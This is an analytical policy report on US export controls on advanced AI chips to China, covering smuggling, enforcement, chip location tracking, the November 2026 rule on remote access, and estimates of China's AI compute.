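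These contracts show that institutions with defence links can still get restricted chips, openly enough that the purchases appear in government records. All the stated purposes are civilian, and the contracts do not show that anyone used the chips for military work. The small total does not rule out larger purchases, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and a secret weapons programme would not normally publish its contracts. Four chips can run a useful model, so stopping every purchase of this size would be much harder than keeping China from building large data centres.

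### Failure or scarcity?

Critics see smuggling on this scale as proof that the restrictions failed. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about three times the 220,000 H100e that China legally imported as H20s before April 2025, and would be roughly a third of all AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Sellers operated openly, and in the two largest alleged schemes, chips worth billions of dollars were moved or went unaccounted for before anyone was charged or blacklisted.

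Supporters of the controls point to resale prices in China, where chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, according to Epoch AI. At those prices, a company with a fixed budget gets half to two-thirds as many chips as it would at the manufacturer's price. Buyers wouldn't pay so much if they could get enough chips legally or if smugglers could meet demand.

But the premium is not always so large. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, only 28% more. In another, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. The 28% premium had to cover the smuggler's costs, risk and profit, which suggests that at least some smugglers found the work fairly easy.

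The amount of smuggled compute is small compared with what American companies own. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All the chips smuggled into China in two years would provide about 60% as much compute as one American site, Colossus 2, has now. Even the upper limit, 1.6 million H100 equivalents, is less than a tenth of what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

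As critics say, enforcement failed to stop smuggling schemes large enough to matter to China's leading AI companies. The restrictions still had an effect, because smuggling supplied only some of the chips that Chinese companies wanted, and at higher prices. Feldgoise thinks that stopping smuggling completely would be impossible and that the realistic aim is to break up the large networks. By that standard, the arrests of 2026 were a late success.

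### Why enforcement was weak

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million in 2024, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. With those resources, it had to police exports of hundreds of kinds of technology to Russia and Iran as well as China. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth more than 12 times BIS's annual budget.

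In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) also blame outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which would pay for more officers abroad to check whether chips are still with their buyers. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources even with this money.

More visits would help only if inspectors could tell real servers from fake ones. Prosecutors say that in the Supermicro case the defendants showed a Commerce Department officer non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China.

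BIS can punish large companies severely once it has a case. In February 2026 it fined the toolmaker Applied Materials $252 million for shipping chipmaking machines without a licence to a Chinese company on the Entity List, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The fine was twice the value of the machines, which is the legal maximum, and more than BIS's 2024 budget. But it came more than three years after the shipments, which took place in 2021 and 2022. A small trading company that exists only to pass on servers has less to lose and can disappear long before a case is ready.

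The law also made the first stage of smuggling easy. Until 19 November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could import advanced AI chips without a US licence, as long as they had no Chinese parent company. An offence occurred only when someone sent the chips on to China. BIS therefore had no licence application to examine before the sale, and it often had no officer nearby afterwards. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have closed this gap.

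BIS now requires licences for those four countries and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia responded by telling its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to the four Asian countries. Malaysia has required its own permits for re-exporting such chips since 2025, according to the Associated Press. But its government admits it has no specific laws against physical re-exports, The Rakyat Post reports.

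Resale also makes enforcement harder. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which may sell to distributors, which sell to resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a later buyer does unless they know that the buyer intends to divert the chips. The companies must investigate warning signs and can't deliberately avoid finding out, but each extra sale makes it harder to prove what they knew.

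Politics may also have slowed enforcement. BIS had added no one to the Entity List for more than a year before it listed Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times. That pause began around the time of the trade truce with China.

### Tracking the chips

BIS has "no reliable way" to know where a chip ends up after it leaves the exporter, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is meant to change that. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have gone to a prohibited country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) explains that the department could choose the method, such as regular inspections or electronic location checks.

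The most promising electronic method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Networks add delays of their own, so a slow answer doesn't prove that a chip has moved.

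Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software. They judged that BIS could rely only on physical inspections and this timing method. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. Avellar and Grunewald also rate the timing method highly, but warn that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. They suggest using it to decide where to send inspectors.

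In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

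On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its location software, Fleet Intelligence. This undermines the claim that chips can't be tracked. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. But Nvidia is expected to ship 5.9 million in 2026 alone.

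Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act, like the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH Acts, has been cleared for inclusion in the annual defence act. Rehman objects that a year is too long to wait and argues that inspections should be unannounced, because regular ones give smugglers time to prepare. The requirement would apply to future exports, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that are probably already in China.

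Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A server that never leaves Singapore could be used by an American company or by a Chinese one that rents it over the internet.

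## Computing power rented abroad and the November 2026 rule

For four years after the first restrictions, a Chinese company could legally use almost any Nvidia chip as long as someone else owned it and kept it outside China. BIS had advised that renting out computing power over the internet was outside its export rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For example, a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba could not buy H100s without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to Alibaba.

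BIS now says the old rules already required an exporter to get a licence if a Chinese company was the real buyer of the chips or would remotely use more than half of a data centre's compute. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deals "contestable". Nvidia seems to have taken the limit seriously. In early November 2026 it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

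### Malaysia's Chinese tenants

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting computing power on a large scale by January 2025. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called it a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of that capacity belonged to American cloud companies, but much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies directly. Malaysia has good relations with Beijing and many Chinese speakers, and it welcomes data centres. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in the industry there and in neighbouring countries, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

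Operators seldom publish how many AI chips they have, but other figures they release sometimes allow a rough estimate. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose main Chinese customer is ByteDance, had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026. At the server prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy the equivalent of about 140,000 H100 chips, more than Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's flagship site at Horinger. Aolani may have paid different prices, and it also has customers other than ByteDance.

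DayOne, also based in Singapore, has large sites in four countries. It used to be the international arm of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, and ByteDance is its biggest customer, according to Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, one of DayOne's smaller tenants, rented 18 megawatts. If the unit got as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2 does, that was enough power for about 21,000 H100e.

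Some of the servers came from Aivres, an American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist. The New York Times found that about $3 billion of Aivres servers with Blackwell chips went to data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Megaspeed and Aolani ran these data centres and rented computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance.

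Renting gave Chinese companies access to chips that Washington had never allowed into China, and by one estimate it supplies about a quarter of their compute in 2026. In a social media post in November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwells (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). His claim leaves open whether the companies rented the chips or got them from smugglers.

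### Two earlier attempts

In its final days, the Biden administration tried to limit how many chips such data centres could buy. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 friendly countries could buy AI chips freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries, including Malaysia, could import them only under certain conditions. Large American cloud companies could apply for a single approval to build data centres around the world. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

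The Diffusion Rule would have left renting legal, as Lennart Heim of RAND pointed out in the same ChinaTalk discussion, but it would have reduced the number of chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies could rent. ByteDance was a major customer before the rule existed, so The Wall Street Journal overstates the decision's effect when it writes that Chinese companies could rent because the Trump administration shelved the rule.

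Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, and companies could not be sure which older requirements still applied. The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries settled one of these doubts, as Crowell & Moring explain. It also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

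In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to the remote use of chips. The House passed the bill, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but then restricted remote access without the new law.

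To do so, BIS treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer" of the chips, which existing law lets it control. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local banks and later rents them to Alibaba, the chips never move, but under the new rule the operator has transferred them to a prohibited use and needs a licence. The theory fits less well where an operator was already serving Alibaba before the rule, because the use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition a licence would lift in such a case, and doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

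### What the rule requires

The rule came out on 16 November and took effect three days later. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which is unusual for an export rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an order from President Trump.

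A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen. The rule also applies if an intermediary rents the chips, or if another company uses them to train a model for a Chinese customer.

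The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Whoever has the chips is responsible for getting a licence, even an operator that had no part in importing them, and American operators abroad are not exempt. Operators that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS confirmed on 1 December that the deadline is 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

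Under the rule, operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". The Wall Street Journal also mentions fines, criminal charges and blacklisting. The threat to future supplies is serious for any operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, however a court might rule on the legal theory.

Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says this applies to indirect as well as direct owners. Under the old rule, a supplier could benefit from not knowing. Now, if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary. Suppliers must also warn buyers who don't need a licence that they will need one if they later rent to Chinese companies on this scale.

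Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These are programs "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank or suggest products and content, such as the one that picks a TikTok user's next video. ByteDance could keep renting chips for its video feeds if it reported the arrangement to BIS, but it could not use the same chips for a chatbot. This will be hard to check because ByteDance and Alibaba do both kinds of work and the same hardware can run either.

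The separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The exemption for American companies applies only if suppliers report their shipments each month. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how well the country enforces export restrictions and cooperates with American officials, according to The National Law Review (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

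A less noticed part of the rule concerns foundries, which must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed two ways of showing that a processor is not such a chip where its designer is from China, certain other countries or the five newly added ones. In those cases, a foundry can generally overcome the presumption only if BIS has approved the designer. This should make it harder for anyone to repeat Sophgo's orders from TSMC.

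### How much is 12 million TPP?

The limit is a TPP of 12,000,000, which equals about 758 H100s at 15,832 each. Press reports round this to 750. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so four racks stay just under the limit and five exceed it.

The limit of 758 H100e is very low for a commercial data centre. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, that many need about 0.65 megawatts, so the 18 megawatts that Megaspeed's unit rented could power about 28 times the limit. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the limit in a small order without a licence.

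A Chinese company could still train a leading model of late 2024 on a cluster of that size, using rented chips that need no licence. DeepSeek's V3 took 57 days to train on 2,048 chips and would take about 154 days on 758. The newest models are much larger, and training one this way would take too long to be competitive.

WilmerHale's summary implies that BIS adds up the compute that all covered customers get from a site. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would then put a data centre over the limit. BIS also adds up the compute at "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system. Unlinked sites count separately, so a company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten. Without fast links between sites, those 7,000 chips could not train one large model together, but each site could run a finished model for users, so the rule restricts training more than inference.

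The rule also applies only to data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the country, although American officials can monitor data centres there much more easily than in Malaysia.

### The first effects

Within days, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million deal to rent Blackwells in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The cluster would have used B300s, among Nvidia's most powerful chips, and could have started operating in 2027. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, when 15% is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot must have badly wanted the chips to accept those terms, so the cancellation is good evidence that the rule had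 an effect quickly.

The reported delays to Chinese models are weaker evidence. Zhipu (Z.AI) planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but did not. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain why a model due that month was already behind schedule. It could delay the model further, and one source thought the release might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

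Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the next one, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027, and that the time between releases could double to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign compute. This is one anonymous person's estimate of a worst case. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the limit applies there too. It also applies in the United Arab Emirates, although BIS has made it easier for companies there to import chips.

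Suppliers have gone further than the law requires. Nvidia distributors have told customers that they will not sell to anyone who rents any compute to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Nvidia's pause on server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries is similarly broad. A distributor that can sell all its stock to other customers gains little from a Chinese-linked sale and risks severe penalties, so this caution may last even if BIS grants licences generously.

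Investors and landlords reacted too. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba's Nvidia computing, gave up a deposit to withdraw from a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect. It had announced the deal four days earlier and has not explained the decision. DayOne told its lenders it was ending its contracts with Megaspeed's unit. In a proposed $6.6 billion loan for another operator, Bridge Data Centres, Citi and JPMorgan added wording that could let them call a default if export restrictions were violated.

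DayOne also put its American stock-market listing on hold, but it had been reconsidering the listing since October, when data-centre shares were falling. Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, presents the region's data centres as investments that have lost their purpose. Whether they have depends on whether other customers replace the Chinese ones. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, thinks only American companies have enough demand to do so. Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

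President Trump may have made this harder on 20 November, when he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (The Jakarta Post, *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad*, 2026). It is unclear whether the tax would also apply to companies that only rent there.

Nvidia has little to lose in the short term. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter without counting any data-centre sales in China.

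### A large change, or a gift to Huawei?

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, calls the rule "a pretty big shift" as long as enforcement is "at least half-hearted". Kevin Kurland, a former BIS official, also calls it significant. Their case depends on how much compute is involved. If a quarter of China's compute comes from chips rented abroad, that would be about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, based on the Institute for Progress' total for that year, and more than Huawei will make.

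Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the limits would harm pre-training most, while stronger defences against distillation would have an effect sooner, by hindering updates to existing models. He expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects the damage to vary by company, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

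The opposing view is that the rule will help Huawei. David Shin, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, expects it to put short-term pressure on China but speed up the country's progress towards making its own chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has publicly thanked Trump and says that overtaking the United States is only a "matter of time". Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research.

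As with the H200, the shortage of Ascends weakens this argument for the next year or two. The rule is more likely to help Huawei through software. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, which it had less reason to do while it could rent Blackwells. Chan thinks the change could eventually make Chinese AI less vulnerable to American restrictions.

Smuggling is a more immediate risk. Some people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to sell their chips into China and disappear. Banned chips sell at a premium there, and an operator that has lost its tenants may have loans to repay. ByteDance can use a chip just as well in Shanghai as in Malaysia, so each chip smuggled into China would undo part of the rule's effect. Large operators are less likely to try this, because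 they need banks, landlords and future supplies from Nvidia.

Inspectors will have a better chance of catching them. BIS had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, and the one in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, including new ones in Malaysia and Thailand, and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money.

### What to watch by February 2027

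The deadline for existing services should be the first real test. BIS has promised to consider applications case by case but has not said what would persuade it to approve one, or what happens to an operator whose application is still pending on 17 February. It is accepting comments until 19 January and could change the rule.

| Evidence | If the change is large | If it is small or smuggling replaces renting |
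|---|---|---|
| Licences for existing services | Few, mostly for clearly commercial work | Enough to cover most of ByteDance's and Alibaba's capacity |
| Tenants in Malaysia | New customers from other countries, at lower rents | The same Chinese users, perhaps behind intermediaries |
| Inspections | Servers are where operators say they are | Servers are missing or fake |
| Price of banned Nvidia servers in China | Rises | Stays level or falls |

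The price is probably the quickest sign, but Beijing could distort it by letting in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. The price would then fall even if nobody smuggled chips from Malaysia.

Model releases will be less useful as evidence, because a model released in January may have finished most of its training before the rule, and a late release may be due to the defences against distillation. The claim about Huawei will take longer still to test. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs, and Chan's benchmark is how well models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips.

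## How much computing power China has, and what it would have had otherwise

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies get from each of their four sources.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
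| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. The low and high ends of its range match the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends. The total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the range is probably too wide.

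Huawei supplied 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese-designed chips, and Alibaba came next with 70,500. But TSMC made nearly 3 million processor dies for Huawei, which would have been enough for all the Huawei chips in this count, since they contain about 1.9 million. Chinese developers also relied on Chinese-designed chips less than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models it examined, released between 2017 and 2024, were trained on Western hardware.

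### A second estimate and an official figure

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, based on how much computing power China's AI services need. He too arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared results only after both had finished.

Corvino estimated that inference needs 237,000 H100e running around the clock. About 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only 1,000 of these, while companies that build AI into their own software need about 50,000. Corvino assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number required for inference to 431,000. Training brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino also assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or not yet installed. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total stock of 2.8 million H100e.

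The agreement is weak evidence because the 20% is a guess. Corvino's range of 10% to 30% gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million H100e. The method also counts some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests or training runs. Only about 271,000 H100e are running at a given moment (237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training). Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million.

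China's official statistics are a better check on the chips inside the country. The government counted 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an earlier Chinese total of this kind in 16-bit operations. On that basis, the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e, since an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

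Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 chips were smuggled, roughly a third of the total, which implies a total of about 2 million. These figures are close, although officials may have left out smuggled chips and included older ones that researchers ignore.

### Why the published totals differ

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the United States accounts for 72% of the compute added since 2022 and China for about 10%. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is higher, at 14%, mainly because it includes rented chips. Without them, its estimate is 9%.

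The Institute for Progress' total of 4.6 million H100e, reported by ServerNews, dates from October 2026. The institute attributed 24% of it to renting and 22% to smuggling, according to Mint, or about 1 million H100e each. The later date could explain most of the difference from ChinaTalk's April total of 2.8 million. China's official total grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report. At that rate, 2.8 million in April would have grown to 4.4 million by October.

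Despite such fast growth, China's share of the world's compute may hardly have changed. Epoch AI found that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Rented computing power is the least certain part of every total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, and the true figure is probably near the low end. A developer can be far from the chips it rents for training, because only the chips within a cluster need fast links to one another. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel to distant data centres. In 2025, however, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs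 on American chips*.

The comparison between Nvidia and Huawei also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold 2.2 million of the 4 million AI chips China bought in 2025, and Huawei sold 812,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, however, reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute. Both can be true because many of Nvidia's chips were H20s, which do arithmetic about a fifth as fast as Huawei's 910C.

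H100e also leaves out the H20's fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e but equal about 1.8 million H100s in combined memory speed. That 1.8 million is four times ChinaTalk's figure for all legal imports. Totals in H100e are therefore a better measure of China's capacity to train models than of its capacity to run them.

### Is the American lead 7, 16 or 50 times?

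Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of compute imply that the United States has about seven times as much as China. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16, a figure from the Institute for Progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that this figure compares the compute of the leading American AI developers with that of their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese developers rent. The larger gap between developers suggests that China's compute is spread more thinly among companies and state data centres.

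80,000 Hours also says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China. This must mean chips that American companies design, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that implies a ratio of between 43 and 111 when the comparison is with Huawei alone. Epoch AI's later and higher estimate of Huawei's output would lower that ratio to about 20.

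The 16-fold figure matters most for model quality. If training compute and efficiency together grow 13.8-fold a year, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should be log(16) ÷ log(13.8) = 1.06 years behind, or about 13 months. The Institute for Progress also arrived at 13 months. Chinese models are actually about six and a half months behind, and the Institute attributes the difference to distillation. By the same formula, doubling China's compute would move its models ahead by only about three months.

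### What China would have bought

Three kinds of evidence help to estimate how much computing power China would have owned if the United States had never limited chip sales. The estimates below are for spring 2026 and assume that the actual rules on chipmaking machines still applied.

The simplest way to estimate how much computing power China would have had without the restrictions is to use its old share of Nvidia's revenue, which McGuire puts at 20–25%. The same share of all 20 million H100e sold worldwide would be 4 million to 5 million. That is too high, because Google and Amazon designed many of those chips and have mostly kept them for their own data centres. If Nvidia made 60% of the total, for example, China's share would be 2.4 million to 3 million. Even this may be too high, because ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the restrictions began and set off a huge rise in American demand.

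Estimates based on spending are much lower. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies will spend $764 billion on capital investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's largest technology companies. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to invest $650 billion in one year.

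China accounts for 12% of the two countries' combined spending, by Goldman's figures, and 12% of their combined compute, by Epoch AI's. Taken at face value, this means China has about as much compute as it is paying for, and the restrictions have barely reduced the amount it has.

| Assumption | China would own (H100e) | Increase over the 1.8 million it owned | Increase over the 2.8 million it could use |
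|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of US and Chinese compute | 2.0 million | 0.2 million | None |
| 20–25% of Nvidia's chips | 2.4–3.0 million | 0.6–1.2 million | Up to 0.2 million |
| 20–25% of all AI chips | 4.0–5.0 million | 2.2–3.2 million | 1.2–2.2 million |

The spending-based estimate is almost certainly too low, because companies can't spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell them. Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. H200 server prices tripled in mainland China, which also suggests that buyers had money to spend.

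Orders for the H200 also suggest unmet demand. Companies applied for licences to buy 3.4 million chips, which would have provided nearly twice the compute that China owned. But they may have asked for more than they needed because they expected officials to cut their requests. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, the chips would have cost $85 billion to $119 billion, about as much as the total investment, including buildings, that China's largest technology companies will make in 2026. Even half that budget would buy 1.5 million to 2 million H200s, with about twice the compute of the chips Huawei will make that year.

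The middle row of the table is the most plausible. Without limits on chip sales, China would probably have owned between a third and two-thirds more compute by spring 2026. But Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad, partly because they couldn't import the same chips, and including this rented compute removes most of the loss. Until then, the limits may have changed where Chinese companies used chips more than how many they could use. The loss should grow if the November 2026 rule cuts off much of the rented compute.

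The closest published calculation is the Institute for Progress' forecast of the American advantage in chips made in 2026. Its ratios imply that China would get 2–5% of the two countries' combined new compute without exports or smuggling, and 13–45% with unlimited exports. China would approach 45% only if its companies spent far more than they do now.

### A forecast that Beijing upset

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, or about 800,000 H100e, not counting rented chips. Grunewald expected legally imported H200s to supply 60% and Huawei's Ascends about 25%, which implies roughly 480,000 H200s and 200,000 H100e of Ascends.

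Neither figure was close. In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, according to AI Central. Nvidia's accounts to late October suggest that it had sold between 70,000 and 95,000 H200s there by then. Huawei is on course to make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s, more than Grunewald expected China to acquire from all sources combined. Grunewald was right that memory was Huawei's main problem, but Huawei partly avoided it by using slower memory in half its chips.

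The forecast for H200s failed because Beijing kept most of them out. Any estimate of what China would have bought without American restrictions could be wrong for the same reason. Beijing might have protected Huawei anyway, although it had much less reason to do so while Nvidia's chips were freely available.

### Technical limits and policy choices

China's shortage has two kinds of cause. Its factories can't make enough good chips, and governments have decided which foreign ones it may have.

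Technical limits keep China from replacing Nvidia. ChangXin Memory now makes HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. SMIC has no EUV machines, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

These limits would matter much less without the restrictions. ChangXin Memory's low yield would hardly affect Huawei if Huawei could still buy HBM from Samsung. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have made 3.8 million H100e in 2026 with unlimited HBM, 2.9 million more than it will make. That is an upper limit, but it suggests that the rules on memory and machines may have reduced China's computing power more than the rules on finished chips did.

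American policy choices did more than smuggling to reduce China's losses. After October 2022, Chinese companies legally bought A800s, H800s, H20s and a similar AMD chip with a combined computing power of about 400,000 H100e. The limits BIS had set allowed these sales. Together with rented chips, these purchases make up half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count. Smugglers supplied only about a sixth. Better enforcement alone would therefore have left most of China's foreign compute in place.

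At least some of this may have been deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that BIS could have restricted remote access by attaching conditions to chip export licences. Leaving remote access open let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies, and preserved a threat Washington could use later.

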